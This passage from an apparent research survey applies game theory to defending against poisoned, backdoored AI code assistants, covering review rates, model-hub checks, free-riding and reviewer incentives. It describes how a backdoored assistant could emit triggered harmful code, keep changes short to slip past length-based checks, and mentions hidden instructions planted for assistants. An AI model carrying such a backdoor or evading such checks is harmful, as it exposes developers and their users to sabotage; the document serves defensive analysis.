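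General computer circuits are much harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, if two cryptographic tools exist. One is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two that behave identically. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and researchers have built this kind of obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

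Deterrence needs far less than the near-certainty that this theory aims for. The defender's chance of winning the game is

½ × (1 − false-alarm rate) + ½ × detection rate

A defender who catches 20% of triggers and wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary inputs wins 59.5% of the time. That would be a poor result in the theory, but it is at the deterrence threshold in the inspection game. At a 50% win rate, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the defender can't stop a fifth of attacks without refusing a fifth of honest requests.

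Neither result transfers directly to code assistants. The result that favors the defender relies on an assumption that fails when the provider chooses its own trigger, as a real provider does. The proof about circuits shows only that some circuits are impossible to defend efficiently, not that a provider could train a useful code assistant with the same property. Both results also concern functions with yes-or-no outputs, whereas a code assistant writes programs, which give a defender more to examine.

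## What can developers, companies and model hubs commit to?

In the inspection game, the developer wants the provider to expect careful review, but the provider knows that the developer would rather skip the review if the model weren't poisoned. A promise to review that the developer couldn't break would solve this problem.

### What a binding promise is worth

Suppose a developer commits to a review rate, and the provider learns the rate before deciding whether to poison the model. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. With the earlier values (*c* = 1, *L* = 100, *d* = 0.5, *g* = 10 and *F* = 40), the provider gains from poisoning only if the developer reviews less than 40% of the code. A developer who commits to slightly more than that gets an honest model. No harmful code arrives and review subtracts about 0.4, so the developer's payoff is about *b* − 0.4,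 compared with *b* − 2 without commitment.

The developer does almost the same amount of review in both cases. The extra 1.6 is the expected loss from harmful code, which has disappeared. The provider is no worse off, since it expected to earn zero anyway. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves the same result for a general class of inspection games and points out that only the inspector can lead in this way, because the other side can't openly announce that it will break the rules.

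Commitment also makes penalties more useful to the developer. If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the required review rate halves and the developer nets *b* − 0.2. Without commitment, the same increase leaves the developer at *b* − 2.

Setting the review rate even slightly too low is dangerous. If the provider's true gain is 11 rather than 10, the required rate is 43%, so a developer who has committed to 41% will certainly receive poisoned code and net about *b* − 80. Committing to 50% instead would subtract only another 0.09 and would deter any provider whose gain was below 13.3, so it makes sense to leave a wide margin. No margin deters a provider that would attack under any policy. If 1% of providers are like this, a developer who reviews 40% nets *b* − 1.2.

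### What the provider has to see

A company could announce that it reviews half of its AI-written code and then review none of it. *Recursive Inspection Games* assumes that the inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a device that picks inspections at random with a probability others can verify. A company could build something similar into its release system, which would use public random numbers to select changes and block each selected change until a named reviewer had signed it. Providers would know the rate but couldn't predict which changes it would select.

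Careful review is harder to commit to. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies defenders who have both observable and unobservable security measures, and a reviewer's attention is unobservable. If the commitment works, reviewers find nothing planted for months and may stop looking hard. If their detection rate *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the required review rate rises to 67%, and a provider gains from poisoning even though the company still reviews half of the code. The company could plant harmless test flaws and publish the share that its reviewers catch.

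Theorists disagree about how clearly the other side must see the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. This is because a follower who is sure what the leader will do dismisses contrary evidence as an error, so the leader can deviate without consequence. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. If players can randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with full commitment when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a similar game in the laboratory and also found evidence against Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

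The effort of observing a commitment may be a bigger obstacle than noise in the observation. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were hidden. A provider that publishes weights to thousands of developers has little reason to study each one's review policy. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) likewise recommends the Stackelberg approach only when attackers watch the defender before they act. A small team's promise to review code is therefore unlikely to deter a malicious provider, but the provider might well read the rules of a model hub or a government buyer.

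A large buyer may keep a commitment to review code even without constant scrutiny. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) models a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker will observe the committed strategy. Suppose a provider expects a buyer to review slightly more than 40% of its code but has some chance of learning the true rate. A buyer who secretly stops reviewing saves 0.4 but loses 100 if the provider finds out and poisons the model, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 0.4%.

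### When there is no best inspection rate

The buyer of an assistant can commit to a payment rule as well as an inspection rate. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who pays according to the quality of the output and a provider that may secretly use a cheaper model. The buyer sees a rough first signal, such as the results of a few tests, and can then pay for a closer inspection.

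In one of their examples, the better model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the buyer, while the cheaper model costs nothing to run and is worth nothing. The buyer can tell them apart only by inspecting, which costs 1. A buyer who always inspects pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, and so gains nothing.

Now suppose the buyer inspects a tenth of the time and pays 10 whenever an inspection finds the better model. The provider still receives 1 on average, so it still uses the better model. The buyer's average inspection cost falls to 0.1, leaving a gain of 0.9. Inspecting 1% of the time and paying 100 raises the gain to 0.99. The buyer always gains by lowering the rate further and raising the payment to match, but a rate of zero would give the provider no reason to use the better model. The buyer therefore has no best commitment, and the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium.

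Saig and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists again if either the buyer cannot commit to inspection probabilities or the payment after an inspection can never exceed the payment without one.

The inspection game would have the same problem if developers could choose the penalty, because the required review rate falls towards zero as *F* grows. In practice, a provider can't pay more than it has, and a court may not be able to make it pay. A deposit is one way to make the penalty credible. If providers had to leave a deposit of 50 with a hub and lost it if caught, *F* would rise from 40 to 90.

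The provider in *Adaptive Contracts* wants to save money, not harm the buyer. A bonus for good code would not stop an intelligence service whose gain comes from outside the contract, and a poisoned assistant would usually earn the bonus. To cover sabotage, the paper's model would need to include a provider's hidden gain from attacks, a penalty that applies after payment, and an inspection that checks for harmful code rather than average quality. The paper's test with coding agents is still suggestive, because when inspection was cheap, the best contract ran the longer set of tests on agents that had passed all of the first ones. Poisoned assistants would be in that group, although more tests of the same kind would probably not expose them.

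### Why users leave the checking to each other

In the game with ten developers, each relied partly on the others to catch an attack. When poisoning is rarer, nobody may check at all. Suppose one provider in 10,000 poisons its model, so *q* = 0.01%. With *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, a review is worth 0.0001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.005 to a single developer. At a review cost of 1, no developer would review alone. But if a thousand developers share the finding in time, one review is worth 5 to them together, a net gain of 4. A shared review breaks even at 200 developers.

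This assumes that everyone would have received the same harmful code. If the model attacks only some users, reviewing one person's code may reveal nothing about the code others receive.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses how people divide this kind of work. When a system's reliability depends on everyone's total effort, or on the best single effort, only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does anything, and the others free-ride on that person's effort. The total is always too low, because that person ignores the benefit to everyone else. Adding more users of the same kind doesn't increase the effort, although the ideal amount grows.

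In the example, a bank that stands to lose 50,000 would value a review at 2.5. The bank would pay for the review on its own, and smaller users could rely on the results. But it would look for the flaws that threaten banks, and it might not publish what it found.

Commitment can make free-riding worse. Varian shows that when one user moves first and the other sees what they did, the system is never more reliable than when both choose at once, and may be less reliable. The first user may commit to doing nothing, which leaves the second to do the work. Similarly, a bank that could announce a binding policy might commit to leaving all testing to others.

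### Checks by hubs and large buyers

A hub can avoid much of this duplication by checking a model once, before anyone downloads it. Providers can also observe a hub's rules more easily than those of a thousand separate teams. The hub could instead check each model when it reaches 200 users. A provider that faked its download count would then only trigger the check sooner.

A hub's check has to deter a provider that can attack every user at once. If a provider gains 10 from each of a thousand users, an attack is worth 10,000, and a penalty of 40 hardly matters. A single check that catches half of poisoned models leaves the provider with an expected gain of 4,980. Eight such checks, if independent, would reduce the chance that a poisoned model passes to 1 in 256, which is just enough to make poisoning unprofitable. If each check cost 1, all eight would cost 0.008 per user. Even at 40 each,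 they would cost 0.32 per user, less than the 0.4 that a lone developer gives up by committing to review. However, it is difficult to find eight checks that don't all miss the same backdoors.

The hub also needs a reason to pay. For the total-effort case, Varian proposes fining whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, a hub facing this fine would value a check at the full 5. But hubs may not be the ones who can find backdoors at the lowest cost, since a provider can test its own model much more thoroughly.

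The main objection is that developers will check less if the hub checks more. Cheng (2005) shows in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because the people in it free-ride.

The same thing can happen here. Suppose 3% of providers poison their models whatever anyone does. Review is then worth 1.5 to each developer, so everyone reviews, and harmful code gets through 1.5% of the time. If a hub removes 40% of the poisoned models, about 1.8% of the remaining models are poisoned. Review is then worth only 0.9, so everyone stops reviewing, and harmful code gets through 1.8% of the time, more often than before the hub stepped in.

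Developers are still better off, netting *b* − 1.8 instead of *b* − 2.5. They lose only if they overestimate the hub. If it removes 10% of the poisoned models but they believe it removes 90%, they stop reviewing and net *b* − 2.7 instead of about *b* − 2.4. A hub that publishes what its checks miss would therefore do more good than one that only displays a badge.

Hubs could also pool information about providers. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared record of the security history of people and AI agents who contribute to open-source projects. A similar record for model publishers would let one developer's discovery of a poisoned model count against every later model from the same account. The record would reveal little about a new account, and *ARMS* excludes stolen accounts from its threat model because reputation requires stable identities.

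### Paying for discovery and repair

Once a poisoned model is found, someone has to remove it and limit the damage. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats discovery and repair as separate investments. Its attacker is an outsider who searches for a way to exploit an AI system, for example by hiding instructions in a document that an assistant will read.

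The defender invests first. Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds flaws before an attack, and μ the rate at which it repairs the system after one, so that an attack lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both rates and then decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the defender finds the flaw first, the attacker gets nothing.

An attacker who searches only a little has a chance of winning this race that is roughly its own search rate divided by *m*. Winning is worth the attacker's gain per unit of time divided by μ. The return on a little searching is therefore proportional to 1/(*m*μ), and the attacker gives up when

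*m*μ ≥ θ

Here θ is the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by how productive its searching is and divided by the cost of a unit of effort.

Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples start with discovery and repair rates of 1 (*m* = μ = 1) and θ = 4. The attacker then wins half of the races. The defender can end the attacks by doubling both rates or by quadrupling either one. The cheapest combination depends on prices. If a unit of discovery costs 0.6 and a unit of repair costs 1.2, their formula gives a discovery rate of 2.83 and a repair rate of 1.41, at a total cost of 1.59. Ending the attacks through discovery alone would cost 1.80.

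Deterring an attacker may cost more than it saves. If the defender loses 8 per unit of time under attack, it should deter the attacker when a unit of discovery costs at most 1 or a unit of repair costs at most 0.25. It should invest nothing extra when a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair costs at least 6. Otherwise, it should improve discovery, repair or both, and accept that some attacks will succeed.

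The table compares a defender who can invest only in discovery with one who can also invest in repair, using prices of 0.6 and 1.2. The total cost is investment plus expected loss. The totals in the second row are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Cost of the attacker's effort | Time under attack, discovery only | Total cost, discovery only | Time under attack, both | Total cost, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
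| 0.125 | 0.79 | 6.57 | 0.30 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 5.73 | 0.25 | 3.71 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.40 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are very cheap, the defender who can choose both spends all of its extra money on repair. In the second row, 58% of attacks succeed with either defender, but faster repair cuts the time under attack by more than half. A hub that is bad at finding backdoors might gain most from quickly removing models and warning users. Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration rather than estimating them from real attacks.

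A malicious provider plants a flaw instead of searching for one, so the race would have to be between defenders looking for the backdoor and the first request that contains the trigger. Suppose such requests arrive at a rate of 1 and the provider gains 4 per unit of time from the first one until the repair. If the discovery rate *m* and the repair rate μ are both 1, its expected gain is 2. Doubling the discovery rate lowers this to 1.33, and doubling the repair rate lowers it to 1. The provider would then compare that gain with the cost of building the model, the expected penalty and the income it could earn honestly, none of which are in the original model.

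Majumdar and Chavan also prove that continued testing eventually closes every flaw in a finite set, provided that each round has at least a fixed chance of finding each flaw and that repairs last. With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to close them all with at least 95% probability. A malicious provider might break the first condition by using a backdoor that no feasible test can find, or the second by putting a new backdoor in the next version.

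### Who should review which change?

A company with limited time must also decide which reviewer sees which change. *PuRe Defender* (Koushyar, Guirguis and Atia) models this as a game between an open-source project and an outsider who submits malicious pull requests. The project assigns requests to maintainers, who differ in skill and may be busy. The attacker sees the whole backlog and who is available, and chooses when to submit.

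The chance that a maintainer catches a malicious request ranges from 10% to 89%, depending on the maintainer's skill and the request's priority. The researchers trained both sides by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many simulated rounds. They based the simulations on two real projects, a small one with three maintainers and a large one with eight.

| How the project assigns requests | Malicious requests caught, small project | Malicious requests caught, large project |
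|---|---|---|
| Trained strategy | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| Most skilled maintainers first | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| At random | 41.6% | 39.1% |

The same reviewers therefore caught about 18 percentage points more when the project assigned them well than when it used the best ones first. In the inspection game, raising *d* from 0.66 to 0.84 would lower the required review rate from 30% to 24%.

These percentages come from a defender with five rounds of training against an attacker with four. When the attacker had five rounds and the defender four, 47.6% of the malicious requests got into the small project. Much of the advantage may come from adapting last, so the results don't show how the two would do at equilibrium.

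The payoffs are also strange because the project gains from being attacked, on average. Catching an urgent malicious request earns it 60, missing one loses it 20, and handling an urgent harmless one earns 2.6. At a 57% chance of detection, an urgent malicious request therefore earns the project an average of 25.6. Even the best trained attacker had a negative average payoff, so it would have done better by submitting nothing and earning zero.

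Koushyar and colleagues did not design the game for a malicious model provider. A poisoned assistant can produce thousands of harmless changes and one harmful one under the same name, in many projects at once, and its provider usually can't see any project's backlog. An adapted game would need one attacker facing many projects, a trigger that determines which changes are harmful, and payoffs under which the project prefers not to face an attack. A company could still match reviewers to risks, for example by sending changes to login or payment code to its best security reviewers.

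### Paying reviewers to be careful

Even a well-chosen reviewer may approve a change without reading it. In *TrustChain-Review*, a reviewer's payoff is a reward plus any gain in reputation, minus effort and the expected penalty for a bad review. Careful review is worthwhile when the extra reward, extra reputation and avoided penalties together outweigh the extra effort. Developers similarly choose between verifying their code and submitting it quickly. The platform chooses between basic checks and stricter ones that permanently record the evidence behind each review.

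The paper states conditions under which each player prefers the careful option, but says that these conditions do not prove that an equilibrium exists. It also derives the risk level above which stricter checks are worthwhile. If stricter checks help only by catching more harmful code, the calculation is the same as for the poisoning rate in the inspection game.

The evidence comes from a simulation with 30 runs of 1,000 reviews each. The author assumed that 15% of reviews were malicious and 20% superficial, and measured how often each system detected them. Utility is the benefit to the platform minus the cost of the checks.

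| System | Malicious reviews detected | Superficial reviews detected | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reputation scores | 52% | 53% | 0.120 | 0.252 |
| Fixed rewards and penalties | 66% | 64% | 0.190 | 0.231 |
| Strict checks for risky changes | 63% | 61% | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| Strict checks for all changes | 79% | 73% | 0.328 | 0.152 |

Strict checks for everything detected the most bad reviews but had the lowest utility. Reserving them for risky changes reduced the cost by 38%, but fixed rewards and penalties did better on every measure in the table. The results depend on the strengths and costs that the author assigned to each system, and the simulation did not use the payoff equations.

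A malicious provider could easily exploit the measure of risk, because it depends only on the length of a change, and strict checks begin at about 853 units of length. A backdoor can fit on one line, so a poisoned assistant could keep its harmful changes short and receive only the basic checks. A better measure would consider what the code can do, such as read passwords or open network connections, and would select some apparently safe changes at random for strict checks.

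*TrustChain-Review* was built to catch careless developers and bad reviewers, and its simulation contains no AI-written code that the author could identify. To cover a malicious provider, it would need a fourth player who gains when harmful code gets through, and a measure of how often reviewers catch that code. It would also have to stop treating the developer who submits the code as the main suspect. Otherwise, a developer whose assistant was poisoned would lose reputation for the attack and might keep quiet about it.
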